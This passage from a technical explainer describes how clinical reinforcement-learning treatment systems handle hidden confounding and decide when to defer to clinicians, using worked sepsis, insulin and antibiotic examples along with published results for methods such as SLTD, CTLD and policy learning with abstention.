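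The bounds from patient records are least useful for unusual treatments, yet a new policy is valuable mainly where it departs from usual care. If only 5% of similar patients had received the dose in the earlier example, the average could lie anywhere between 82.5 and 196.5 mg/dL, and almost any simulator's prediction would fall within that range.

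## Uncertainty from unrecorded reasons for treatment

Cornish and colleagues' bounds are wide because they allow for clinicians choosing a treatment for any reason. Narrower bounds require an assumption about how strongly unrecorded reasons influence the choice. Several deferral methods state this assumption explicitly and defer the decision when it isn't enough to determine which treatment is better.

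### How accurate records mislead

Suppose a group of sepsis patients have identical charts and might receive a vasopressor. Half look ill to an experienced nurse, with cold, mottled skin, and half look fairly well, but nobody records this. The drug raises survival by 10 percentage points in both halves, from 50% to 60% in the ill-looking patients and from 80% to 90% in the others. Clinicians give it to 80% of the ill-looking patients and 20% of the others.

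Survival is then 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 66% among treated patients and 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 80 = 74% among untreated patients. A simulator learned from these records predicts that the drug lowers survival by 8 percentage points, and more records would only bring its estimate closer to that wrong value. A policy trained in the simulator would withhold the drug from everyone, with a predicted survival of 74%. Actual survival would be 65%, down from 70% under the clinicians. The simulator's predictions match the outcomes as long as clinicians keep choosing treatments as before, so the error would show up only after the policy changed how patients were treated.

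Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, describe this problem in terms of "compatible worlds", meaning different models that produce exactly the same records. In one world the drug really does lower survival by 8 points and there is no hidden factor. In another, the nurse's impression matters and the drug raises survival by 10. The networks in an ordinary ensemble all assume the first world, so they agree with each other. Pace and colleagues therefore add a third term to the law of total variance, with $w$ standing for the world:

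$$\mathrm{Var}(Q) = \text{aleatoric} + \text{epistemic} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\left(\mathbb{E}[Q \mid w]\right)}_{\text{delphic}}$$

If everyone received the drug, survival would be 66% in the first world and 75% in the second. If both worlds are equally plausible, the delphic part of the uncertainty has a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, and even infinite data would not reduce it.

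### Limiting the hidden influence

The *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, limits how far hidden factors can change the odds of treatment. Let $e(x)$ be the share of patients with recorded features $x$ who receive the treatment, and $e(x,u)$ the probability of treatment once the hidden factors $u$ are known too. The model assumes that for every patient

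$$\frac{1}{L} \le \frac{e(x,u)}{1-e(x,u)} \Big/ \frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)} \le L$$

With $L = 1$, hidden factors have no influence. If half the patients receive the treatment and $L = 1.5$, a hidden factor can move a patient's chance of treatment to anywhere between 40% and 60%. In the vasopressor example, the nurse's impression moved that chance to 20% or 80%, which are odds of 1 to 4 and 4 to 1, so $L$ was 4.

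Now suppose that clinicians treat half of a different group of similar patients, and that 70% of the treated and 62% of the untreated survive. The apparent benefit is 8 percentage points. To check it, we need to know what share of the untreated patients would have died if treated. Among the treated, that share is 30%. Because hidden factors change the odds of treatment by at most a factor of $L$, the share among the untreated must be between $0.30/L$ and $0.30L$.

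At $L = 1.1$, between 27.3% and 33.0% of the untreated would have died with treatment, so between 67.0% and 72.7% would have survived. Averaging this with the 70% observed in the treated half gives a survival rate of 68.5% to 71.4% if everyone were treated. The same calculation for withholding treatment from everyone gives 60.1% to 63.7%. The benefit is therefore at least 68.5 − 63.7 = 4.8 points and at most 71.4 − 60.1 = 11.3 points. (Above an $L$ of about 1.6, similar limits on the share of survivors also come into play.)

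These figures agree with the general formula in *B-Learner* (Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues, 2023), which gives *sharp* bounds. Every value inside sharp bounds is compatible with both the data and the chosen $L$, so narrowing them requires a further assumption.

| $L$ | Possible chance of treatment | Benefit in points | System's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +8 | Recommend |
| 1.1 | 48% to 52% | +4.8 to +11.3 | Recommend |
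| 1.27 | 44% to 56% | 0 to +16 | Borderline |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | −5.8 to +22.5 | Defer |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | −46 to +54 | Defer |

The recommendation holds only if $L$ is below 38/30, or 1.27, the ratio of the two death rates. So a hidden factor that moves the chance of treatment from 50% to 44% or 56% could explain the entire benefit. This result is pessimistic because the model limits only the factor's link with treatment and allows the factor to predict death perfectly, whereas a nurse's impression is a much weaker predictor.

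More data of the same kind would reduce the error due to chance but would not narrow the bounds. With 500 patients in each group, the 8-point benefit has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and with 50,000 in each group the margin is 0.6. But the bounds at $L = 1.5$ would run from −5.8 to +22.5 even if we knew the survival rates exactly.

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) notes that measuring the missing factor can reduce this uncertainty. A hospital could ask nurses to record their impression, or look for a measurement that partly reflects the missing factor. In heart failure, for example, two routine blood measurements, haematocrit and haemoglobin, can stand in for congestion. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses such stand-ins to calculate valid ranges for a policy's value.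 The method needs assumptions about how the stand-ins relate to the hidden factor, and the ranges are wider than they would be without confounding.

### Choosing L

No dataset can determine the right $L$, because the records are the same whether or not a hidden factor exists. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves the choice to policymakers' prior beliefs, which gives a hospital little guidance. Oprescu and colleagues describe two ways to make the choice more concrete.

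One way to choose $L$ is to hide a recorded variable and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change without it. Suppose that leaving out lactate changes them by up to a factor of 1.5. If clinicians think the nurse's impression influences treatment about as much as lactate does, $L$ should be at least 1.5, and the system should defer in the example above. The other way is to start from the value of $L$ at which the recommendation fails, here 1.27, and ask clinicians whether an unrecorded reason that strong is plausible. This seems more useful on a ward, because nobody has to settle on an exact value.

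Both become difficult when a few patients have very strong hidden reasons, because the limit has to hold for every patient. Nanayakkara and colleagues' data did not include families' decisions to stop aggressive treatment. If such a decision cut a patient's chance of receiving a vasopressor from 50% to 5%, $L$ would have to be 19. Even the nurse's impression, a milder case with $L = 4$, gives bounds of −43 to +33 points. These contain the true benefit of 10 points, but a system that used them would always defer. Causal bounds are therefore practical only where the charts include most of what clinicians consider.

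### Turning bounds into a deferral rule

The table's rule of deferring when the bounds include zero comes from Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding*. They tested it on IHDP, a standard benchmark that combines real data about infants with simulated outcomes, after hiding one variable that affected both treatment and outcome. The error rate fell as the system deferred more cases. Deferring on statistical uncertainty alone or on hidden confounding alone helped, but both mattered, as did a shortage of comparable patients.

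Gutman and colleagues' framework combines these checks. It defers if the joint statistical and causal interval includes zero, or if clinicians almost always choose the same treatment for similar patients. The researchers applied it to the decision whether to reduce the dose of diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) in hospital patients with heart failure who had developed kidney injury. The conditions were favourable because there was no clear guideline and the records held about 200 variables, including every factor that the clinicians on the project said might affect their choice.

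Of 530 test cases, 461 had enough comparable patients on both treatments, and the system deferred the other 69. At $L = e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1, it also deferred 139 of the 461, roughly 30%, even though an $L$ of 1.1 barely changes the chance of treatment. Gutman and colleagues used a single best estimate for the statistical part, and including its margin of error would have led to more deferrals.

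The main results leave out the causal deferrals. Kidney function returned on average 22% of the way to normal under the doctors' treatment, and an estimated 41% to 46% under the two best policies. Those estimates assume no hidden confounding. Reducing the dose for everyone would have done about as well (38%), but it appeared to increase readmissions for heart failure, which one of the two policies reduced.

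An interval that includes zero shows only that either treatment might be better, not how well the clinician would do. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams*, Gao and Yin (2023) account for the clinician's performance by training a treatment policy together with a router that assigns each patient to the policy or the clinician. They judge the result by the worst case that $L$ allows.

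The worked example shows why this makes sense. If the system defers and clinicians continue as before, 66% of patients survive. This figure comes straight from the records and doesn't depend on $L$. If the system treats everyone, at least 68.5% survive at $L = 1.1$, but possibly only 62.5% at $L = 1.5$. It should therefore treat at $L = 1.1$ and defer at $L = 1.5$. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) also uses sharp bounds, but its policies cannot defer. At $L = 1.5$, such a policy would have to choose between treating everyone, with a worst-case survival rate of 62.5%, and treating no one, with a worst-case rate of 52.5%.

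Gao and Yin tested their method on synthetic data, lending data, a stroke trial with simulated outcomes, and decisions labelled by people. This kind of research needs simulated outcomes because real records contain the result of only one treatment per patient, so they can't show whether deferring was the right choice.

### Deferring less often

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, argue that worst-case methods can be too cautious. Their method, CTLD, calculates one interval for the outcome with treatment, $I_1$, and another for the outcome without it, $I_0$. It then sets the probability of deferral to the share of the combined range where the two overlap:

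$$p_{\text{defer}} = \frac{|I_0 \cap I_1|}{|I_0 \cup I_1|}$$

At $L = 1.1$ the survival intervals in the worked example don't overlap, so this probability is zero. At $L = 1.5$ the intervals run from 62.5% to 75.0% with treatment and from 52.5% to 68.3% without it. They overlap by 5.8 points out of a combined range of 22.5, so the probability is 0.26.

CTLD also assigns probabilities to the two treatments, based on the distance between the intervals' midpoints divided by the combined range. Here they are 0.68 for treating and 0.32 for withholding. CTLD trains a network to reproduce all three numbers, and the final policy picks the option with the largest. A network that reproduced them exactly would recommend treatment at $L = 1.5$, although treatment might lower survival by 5.8 points. Since one of the two treatments always has a probability of at least 0.5, CTLD defers only when the intervals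 overlap by more than half, whereas a rule that defers whenever the treatment effect could be zero does so at any overlap.

That helps explain CTLD's low deferral rate. On 200 versions of the IHDP benchmark, it deferred less than a third as often as CARED, an earlier method that weighs the downsides of deferring against those of acting, and achieved better outcomes than nearly all the other learned policies. No hospital will know its true $L$, so a method should perform well even when the assumed value is wrong. On synthetic data with a true $L$ of about 12, CTLD performed well across assumed values from 1.1 to 55, while CARED and Gao and Yin's method performed much worse when the assumed value was far from the truth.

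The results still describe average outcomes in simulated populations. A hospital may reasonably prefer the stricter rule, and accept more handovers, for a treatment that might cause serious harm. Li and colleagues also assume that clinicians who receive a deferred case will act exactly as they did in the records, using whatever unrecorded information they had then.

### Abstaining when good policies disagree

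*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between policies to decide when to abstain. Its algorithm uses half the data to find the policy with the best estimated outcomes and others that are nearly as good. It lets the system abstain where one of these policies disagrees with the best one, and uses the other half of the data to choose the final version. During training, the reward for abstaining is the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus $p$.

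The method is designed for statistical uncertainty from limited data and assumes no hidden confounding. With enough records from the vasopressor example, all the near-optimal policies would withhold the drug, so the system would confidently make the wrong choice.

It is linked to the simulator-reality gap, however. Sawarni and colleagues prove that if real outcomes may differ from the training data by up to an average distance $\alpha$, then choosing the policy with the best worst case is equivalent to training with a bonus of $\alpha/2$. If survival on a new ward could differ by up to 10 points, the bonus is 5 points. In the worked example, treating gains only 4 points over the average of the two treatments, so the system abstains. This protects against a shift in outcomes whatever its cause, but somebody still has to choose $\alpha$, as with $L$.

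In their simulations, Sawarni and colleagues used an existing policy wherever the learned policy abstained, and adopted the combination only if a statistical test showed an improvement. Over more than 2,000 runs, the share of wrongly adopted policies stayed at or below the intended 5%. With 1,000 or more cases, the method improved on the existing policy more often than the other methods did, but with 500 or fewer, choosing the policy that looked best and applying the same test worked better.

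### When every outcome is known

Antibiotic treatment is one of the few settings where deferral can be tested on real patients without hidden confounding. Doctors usually prescribe for a urinary tract infection immediately, and a laboratory later tests whether the bacteria resist each of several drugs. These include drugs the patient never took, so doctors' unrecorded reasons for a prescription can't distort the comparison.

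*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) used 15,806 samples from 13,682 women in Boston. The learned policy chose among four antibiotics, two of them broad-spectrum drugs that doctors try to save for resistant infections. For 11.9% of 3,941 later samples, doctors had prescribed a drug that the bacteria resisted. Without deferral, the policy reduced this to 8.9% while using slightly fewer broad-spectrum drugs.

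Boominathan and colleagues then added deferral as a fifth option, with a reward equal to that of the doctor's own choice plus a bonus. Larger bonuses led to more deferrals, and the system learned to keep the cases where doctors did worst. As the deferral rate rose from 45% to 85%, the reduction in ineffective treatment on the remaining cases grew from 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points, and the reduction in broad-spectrum prescriptions from 20 to 29 points.

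Raising deferral from 45% to 85% nevertheless reduced the benefit across all patients. A 2.0-point reduction in 55% of cases prevents about 1.1 ineffective prescriptions per 100 patients, while a 3.1-point reduction in 15% of cases prevents about 0.5. The higher deferral rate would be worthwhile only if fewer interruptions made doctors more likely to follow the advice, which is one reason Boominathan and colleagues give for limiting how often it is given. Resistance in a laboratory is also not the same as treatment failure in a patient, and few other treatments have a test that shows what every alternative would have done.

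### From one decision to many

All these methods except Pace and colleagues' handle a single decision. Gutman and colleagues call extending them to a full course of treatment challenging, because each further decision leaves fewer patients with comparable histories. Even if the AI Clinician had only two options at each of its 18 steps, there would be 262,144 possible treatment sequences, or about 19 for every patient in its training set.

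The assumption about hidden factors also has to cover every step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods that apply a limit like $L$ at each decision. Small influences can then multiply. If a hidden factor multiplies the odds of treatment by 1.1 at each of 18 steps, the combined multiplier is 1.1¹⁸, or about 5.6. At 1.5 per step, it is almost 1,500.

A worst-case version of the value calculation accounts for this by subtracting a penalty at each step, which depends on $L$ and on how bad the worst next states are. In the worked example, treating everyone had an apparent survival rate of 70% and a worst case of 68.5% at $L = 1.1$, a penalty of 1.5 points. Penalties of that size at each of 18 steps would add up to roughly 25 points at the AI Clinician's discount factor. That total may be too pessimistic, because the calculation can assume a new worst case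 every four hours, while a hidden factor such as frailty stays much the same throughout a hospital stay.

Pace and colleagues treat the hidden factor as fixed for each patient. They train several models that each infer the factor from the patient's whole history and use it to predict the clinicians' choices and the resulting value. The models start from different assumptions about the factor, and the variance between their value estimates is the delphic uncertainty. Pace and colleagues subtract a multiple of this variance from the targets in conservative Q-learning, so the policy avoids treatments whose value depends heavily on the hidden factor. This improved the learned policies in a sepsis simulator that concealed whether patients had diabetes. But a handful of trained models covers only some of the explanations that fit the data, and the true one may not be among them.

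Their policy avoids uncertain treatments but never hands over to a clinician. A hospital could have it hand over when the delphic uncertainty exceeds a threshold, but a full deferral rule would also have to compare handing over now with waiting one more step, as Joshi and colleagues do for other kinds of uncertainty. Under hidden confounding, the estimated value of each option would be a range, and the two ranges could overlap.

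## Deciding when to hand over

The system needs a rule for using disagreement scores, residuals and causal bounds to decide when to hand over to a clinician. The simplest rule compares one number with a threshold. More careful rules also account for how well the clinician would do and what happens if the handover is delayed.

### A fixed uncertainty threshold

Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, built a treatment system that queries an expert when five Q-networks disagree. For each treatment $a$, it divides the standard deviation of the five Q-values, $\sigma_a$, by the size of their mean, $\mu_a$. This ratio is the coefficient of variation. The largest ratio among all the treatments gives the score:

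$$u(s) = \tanh\left(\max_a \frac{\sigma_a(s)}{|\mu_a(s)|}\right)$$

The tanh function keeps the score below 1 and hardly changes small values. The system queries an expert when the score is above 0.2, which happens roughly when the standard deviation for any treatment is more than a fifth of the mean.

The score depends on where the reward scale puts zero. Suppose the networks value a dose at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. The mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 1.6, so the score (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.13, which is too low to trigger a query. If the developers shift the reward scale so that every Q-value is 8 lower, the best treatment and the amount of disagreement stay the same, but the mean falls to 4 and the score rises to 0.40, which triggers a query. Qin and colleagues set zero at the average reward in the training data, so even slight disagreement could trigger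 a query for a patient with average prospects. Networks that agree on the best dose can also trigger a query by disagreeing about a dose that the system would never choose.

Qin and colleagues tested the system only on synthetic patients, with ten features and five possible treatments. After 1,000 steps, the stream switched to older patients. The system queried an expert at 13% of steps, compared with 14% to 21% for four other learning algorithms under the same rule. With hourly decisions, 13% would mean about three queries a day for each patient.

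A low query rate is useful only if the queries fall on the right cases, and the study did not measure whether they caught wrong decisions. The safety scores do not show this either, because every algorithm had the same perfect score, which came from fixed limits on vital signs and drugs. The system also queries the expert to retrain its networks, not to hand over a decision. It collects uncertain cases and sends the expert a varied batch, and waiting for that batch to fill would be too slow to protect Ruth at 15:30.

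### Comparing the system with the clinician

A handover is justified only if the clinician is expected to do better than the system, and even a perfect estimate of the system's uncertainty can't establish that. Suppose the networks disagree widely about one patient and the system's dose has an expected loss of 8, but the case is so unusual that the clinician's expected loss is 9. Handing over would increase the expected loss. For Ruth at 15:00, handing over would help even though the networks agree, because a nurse who knows about the walk would stop the pump.

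*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states the general rule that a system should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) applies similar reasoning to out-of-distribution cases. Its method sends unfamiliar cases to people, but tunes the threshold for "unfamiliar" because the algorithm may still do better than people on cases that are only slightly unusual.

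Methods called *learning to defer* learn this comparison from examples. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel brought the expert's performance into training by learning a separate function that decides when to reject a case. Mozannar and Sontag later trained the prediction and the deferral decision together. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the second approach. Let $x$ be the recorded features, $y$ the right answer and $m$ the expert's answer. The best rule is to defer when

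$$P(m = y \mid x) \ge \max_{k} P(y = k \mid x)$$

The left side is the expert's chance of being right, and the right side is the chance that the system's best guess is right. For a patient with a 70% chance of sepsis, the system's best guess is "sepsis". If experts are right about 80% of similar patients, the system should defer.

To learn this rule, the network treats "defer" as an extra answer alongside "sepsis" and "no sepsis". Its training loss for one case is

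$$-\log p_y - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

Training on each case raises the score of the right answer, and also raises the score for deferring if the expert got the case right. For patients like this one, the loss is smallest when the three outputs are in the proportions 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, which scale to 39%, 17% and 44%. Deferral has the largest share, so the network defers, as the rule requires.

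This works for diagnosis, where someone eventually learns the right answer. Treatment records rarely contain the right answer, since they show the result of only one treatment per patient.

### Why one-step rules can be late

Learning to defer also treats each case as separate from the next. That is reasonable in forecasting. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that consulting a forecaster changes which forecasts the system observes, but not the quantity it is trying to predict. In treatment, however, today's dose affects the patient's condition tomorrow.

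Suppose Ruth's glucose at 16:00 will be about 140 mg/dL whether the pump is on or off, because insulin takes time to act. A rule that looks only one hour ahead would not call a clinician at 15:00, and by the time the danger is one hour away, the insulin is already in her body. But if the chance that she is unusually sensitive is really 20%, calling a clinician who would stop the flow at 15:00 raises her expected reward at 17:00 by 2.9 points.

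Waiting has some value, because the next reading may show that nobody needs to come. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which each delay may bring useful evidence but risks an irreversible action.

### Sequential Learning-to-Defer

Joshi and colleagues designed Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD) for this problem. It requires a fixed, already trained treatment policy, treatment records from the hospital that will use the policy, and an estimate of how clinicians there treat patients in each state.

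SLTD uses the records to calculate the kind of posterior over transition probabilities described earlier. It fits a separate posterior for each time step, to allow for patients responding differently later in treatment. It then draws many complete models from these posteriors (Joshi and colleagues used 200).

In every sampled model, the program works backwards from the last step. For each state $s$ and step $t$, it calculates two values:

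- $V_{\text{wait}}$, the value if the system chooses the treatment at this step
- $V_{\text{now}}$, the value if the clinician chooses it

From the next step onward, both calculations follow the same mixture of system and clinician, as set by the deferral rule for the later steps. The two values therefore differ only because of who decides now, and comparing them amounts to comparing a handover now with one that comes a step later at the earliest. With $K$ sampled models $M_k$ and a cost $c$ for each handover, the estimated probability that deferring now is better is

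$$\tilde g(s,t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[V_{\text{wait}}^{M_k}(s) < V_{\text{now}}^{M_k}(s) - c\right]$$

The system defers if this share exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Because the values include everything up to the end of treatment, SLTD can defer while the patient still looks well, if waiting would lead to harm that a later handover couldn't undo.

### One decision, worked through

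Suppose the program draws ten models for a patient in Ruth's state. The values below are total rewards on the glucose risk scale, with a penalty of 0.5 for handing over.

| Sampled model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System decides now | −6.0 | −5.2 | −3.0 | −7.5 | −4.4 | −3.1 | −5.8 | −2.6 | −4.9 | −6.3 |
| Clinician decides now | −4.0 | −4.1 | −3.2 | −4.6 | −3.5 | −2.8 | −4.3 | −3.4 | −4.2 | −4.1 |
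| Gain from deferring | 2.0 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 | −0.8 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

The gain exceeds the cost in seven models. In model 6 the clinician would do slightly better, but not by enough to justify the interruption. The estimated probability is 0.7, so the system defers if $\tau$ is 0.5 but carries on if $\tau$ is 0.8. With a cost of 1, the gain would exceed the cost in only five models, and the system would carry on at either threshold.

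The penalty for handing over is hard to choose because it must be in the same units as the reward. On the glucose risk scale, 0.5 is roughly the difference between single readings of 139 and 153 mg/dL, and few nurses would want a call about that. Joshi and colleagues leave the choice to clinical experts and suggest a smaller penalty in critical care than in chronic care.

The rule counts models and ignores the size of the gain, so at $\tau = 0.8$ the system keeps control of this patient even though the average gain of 1.1 is twice the cost. The problem is worse when severe harm is rare. If nine models show no gain and the tenth shows a gain of 25, about the penalty for a glucose of 70 mg/dL, the average gain is 2.5. But the system defers only if $\tau$ is below 0.1, because only one model in ten shows a gain. A hospital that worries about such harm should set a very low threshold or average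 the gains instead.

### Results in simulated patients and HIV records

Joshi and colleagues compared SLTD with three simpler versions. One assumed that patients' responses stay the same throughout treatment ("fixed dynamics" in the table), one considered only immediate rewards when deciding whether to defer, and one used a single sampled model instead of 200. The table gives the value of each, without subtracting the penalty for handovers, and the deferral rate in brackets.

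| Method | Toy problem | Diabetes simulator | HIV, first case | HIV, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLTD | 8.0 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |
| Fixed dynamics | 5.6 (100%) | 34.3 (100%) | 11.0 (63%) | 4.3 (32%) |
| Immediate rewards only | 5.6 (100%) | 36.8 (41%) | 9.7 (53%) | 4.6 (34%) |
| One sampled model | 8.0 (51%) | 36.7 (30%) | 9.3 (52%) | 6.5 (37%) |
| Policy alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
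| Clinician alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |

The toy problem has eight states, and only state 6 is bad, with a reward of −5. The policy makes its mistakes earlier, in states 2, 3 and 4, where the immediate reward is still good. With no penalty for handovers, SLTD deferred in those earlier states, while the version that used only immediate rewards did not defer until state 6.

The diabetes test comes closest to Ruth's situation. Joshi and colleagues used an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator and gradually changed each virtual adolescent's parameters, including insulin sensitivity, into those of another adolescent over 24 hours. The policy had learned from patients whose parameters stayed fixed. The policy and clinician together did better than either one alone, and the clinician made 60% fewer decisions than when treating without the policy. But the system made a decision every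 15 minutes, so deferring 40% of them still means about 38 handovers a day for one patient.

The "clinician" in this test is also a program. Joshi and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on the changing patients and then made it act at random some of the time. Its training therefore covered how the patients would change, an advantage that a real nurse may or may not have.

Looking ahead made little difference in the diabetes simulator, where the version that used immediate rewards scored 36.8. Madras and colleagues' one-step method, adapted to treatment, deferred 33% of the time and scored 35.4, slightly better than the clinician alone. Mozannar and Sontag's method deferred 1% of the time and scored −15.2, worse than the policy without deferral. Joshi and colleagues think that treatment effects in this simulator appear soon enough for short-term methods to work. The evidence for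 looking further ahead comes mainly from the toy problem and HIV.

The HIV tests used the records of 32,960 patients, who were followed for 14 years on average, and divided time into steps of four to six months. In the first case, the policy chose among first-line drug combinations, and deferring meant switching to the second-line treatment that guidelines recommend when the virus may have become resistant. Using one sampled model instead of 200 cut the value from 14.8 to 9.3 and raised the deferral rate from 34% to 52%. The extra handovers did not help because they came in the wrong states. A single sampled model can be misleading when the records leave the transitions uncertain, and averaging over many models corrects for this.

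In diabetes there was little epistemic uncertainty to average over. In one handover, it made up only 1% of the variance in the outcome, so a threshold on it might well have missed this case. SLTD deferred because the clinician was likely to do better, and it could calculate this only because it had records of the changed patients.

The HIV figures are weaker evidence than the diabetes ones. No patient followed the deferral rule, so Joshi and colleagues calculated the values in a model fitted to the records, and errors in that model would affect those values. SLTD's lead over the clinician in the first case, 14.8 against 14.1, is also within the margins of error. In every test, they reported the best of 66 combinations of $c$ and $\tau$, but a hospital could not try all 66 on its own patients to find the best one.

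### What the method has to know

SLTD deals with the simulator-reality gap by learning from data at the real site. This takes a lot of data, and much more when each time step has a separate posterior. With a table the size of the AI Clinician's, SLTD would have to estimate 337,500 sets of probabilities over 18 steps from at most 246,000 recorded transitions. Most posteriors would barely differ from the developers' starting assumptions unless the method pooled data across neighbouring steps or similar states.

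The estimated value of deferring also depends on a model of the clinician. Joshi and colleagues assume that the clinician who takes over will behave as clinicians did in the records and act within the same time step. If a nurse takes 15 minutes to reach Ruth, deferring is worth less than estimated, so the system should call sooner.

Unrecorded reasons for treatment can also bias the comparison. In the earlier vasopressor example, nearly all the sampled models would wrongly rank withholding the drug above giving it, so SLTD would let the policy withhold it. The causal bounds in the previous section address this error, which drawing more models from the same posterior would not fix.

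The posterior must also give reasonable weight to the true dynamics, and the version with fixed dynamics violates this condition. In diabetes it deferred every decision, but in the second HIV case it deferred less often than SLTD and did worse than the clinician alone. *Pre-emptive learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021), the first version of the work, also reports results on a sepsis simulator, where the policy alone scored −0.83. SLTD raised this to −0.34, but the version with fixed dynamics lowered it to −1.46, so a deferral rule based on a wrong model can be worse than no deferral rule.

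Even good local records may not protect Ruth. Suppose 20 of 1,000 earlier patients in her state were unusually sensitive to insulin because they were about to exercise. The sampled models will all estimate the chance of this sensitivity at about 2%. Stopping the pump becomes better only at 4.4%, so handing over won't be the better choice under any of them. SLTD has learned the right average for the hospital, but Ruth's state doesn't include her walk, so the residual checks described earlier are still necessary.

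### The first patients at a new hospital

Before a hospital has any records for SLTD, the posterior is the same as the prior, so the choice of prior determines how the first patients are treated. Suppose the policy would continue insulin in Ruth's state and the clinician would stop it. If handovers carry no penalty, deferral is better under any sampled model that puts the chance of unusual sensitivity above 4.4%. With a prior that treats every chance from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, 95.6% of sampled models are above that threshold before the first patient arrives.

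If none of the first $n$ patients turns out to be sensitive, the share becomes $0.956^{\,n+1}$. At $\tau = 0.5$ the system hands over until it has 15 such records for this state and treatment, and at $\tau = 0.2$ until it has 35. It therefore makes more decisions itself as the evidence accumulates. It would collect enough records quickly for common states but might never do so for a rare one.

Developers may want to speed this up by using simulated patients as the prior, but this can reintroduce the simulator-reality gap. Suppose they count 1,000 simulated patients, 20 of them sensitive, as if they were real. If 10 of the first 50 real patients are sensitive, the true chance is probably near 20%, but the combined estimate is only 2.9%. The estimate would pass 4.4% only after about 150 real patients with the same rate of sensitivity. With the uninformative prior, it would be 21% after 50 patients.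 Simulated patients should therefore count for much less than real ones, perhaps as a handful of records in each state.

While the records accumulate, clinicians can make all the decisions and the system can log what it would have done. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) shows how a system might use partial records from this period. The method needs states and doses from the old hospital, but only states from the new one. The paper suggests one use could be a sepsis policy for a hospital where exact doses are not available.

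Suppose every patient with low blood pressure at the old hospital also had high lactate, and clinicians gave all of them vasopressors. Two policies fit these records. One gives the drug whenever pressure is low, and the other also requires high lactate. When a patient with low pressure and normal lactate arrives at the new hospital, the policies disagree, so the system hands over.

Very many policies might fit the old records, and stopping whenever any of them disagreed would mean stopping constantly. Goel and colleagues prove that a small set is enough. Their algorithm uses the state records from the new hospital to choose a few policies that, for almost all of those patients, would disagree at least as early as any other single policy would. They also bound the total loss when an expert takes over, including damage the system did before the handover.

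The guarantees hold for any change in how patients respond, but they are weak for a small hospital. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, 58,000 courses of treatment from each hospital would guarantee that the system stops in at most 7% of courses at the old hospital. At the new hospital, the cost before stopping could still exceed the clinicians' by up to 28% of the largest possible cost. These are worst-case limits, and real performance could be much better.

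The method is also designed only to match the clinicians, whereas SLTD can combine them with a policy that is better in some states. Its basic version assumes that clinicians at both hospitals follow the same policy, although Goel and colleagues extend it to cases where they differ. The method would not help Ruth at 15:00 either. All the policies that fit the old records might prescribe the same usual dose for her ordinary state.

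### When the deferral rule is out of date

A learned deferral rule is itself a model, and it can fail on new patients along with the treatment policy because it uses old data to estimate when the system is right and when the expert is right.

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned deferral methods with thresholds on five uncertainty estimates, using systems that detect glaucoma and a set of 101,442 eye photographs. Even on ordinary images, one learned method improved accuracy only up to a deferral rate of about 15%, and the other only up to about 40%. One of them had learned to defer mostly the images that showed glaucoma, regardless of whether it would have classified them correctly. On images with added noise, it deferred cases that it would have got right and kept ones that it got wrong.

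Some of the simple thresholds performed better. The best used SWAG, a method that draws several versions of a network from the weights it passed through during training. But with thresholds based on Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy on the remaining images fell as the system deferred more. On photographs from a different camera, none of the models classified acceptably, so the researchers did not test deferral. In that situation the hospital should switch the system off, because no choice of which cases to defer can make it accurate enough to use.

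Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* that a system in a changing environment should switch between deferral rules according to its epistemic uncertainty. Pearson's 2024 thesis of the same name describes an early version for detecting bank fraud. A conformal method first checks whether a case resembles the training data. If it does, a learned rule assigns it to the model or to the most suitable expert. Otherwise the case goes straight to an expert.

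Pearson added noise to a fifth of the test cases and set the deferral rate at 40%. Under heavy noise, the loss from errors was 5.89 per 100 cases with learned deferral alone, hardly better than the 6.08 from choosing cases at random. Switching reduced it to 4.83. Switching helped less when the noise affected only features such as employment status: the loss was 5.07 with learned deferral and 4.81 with switching.

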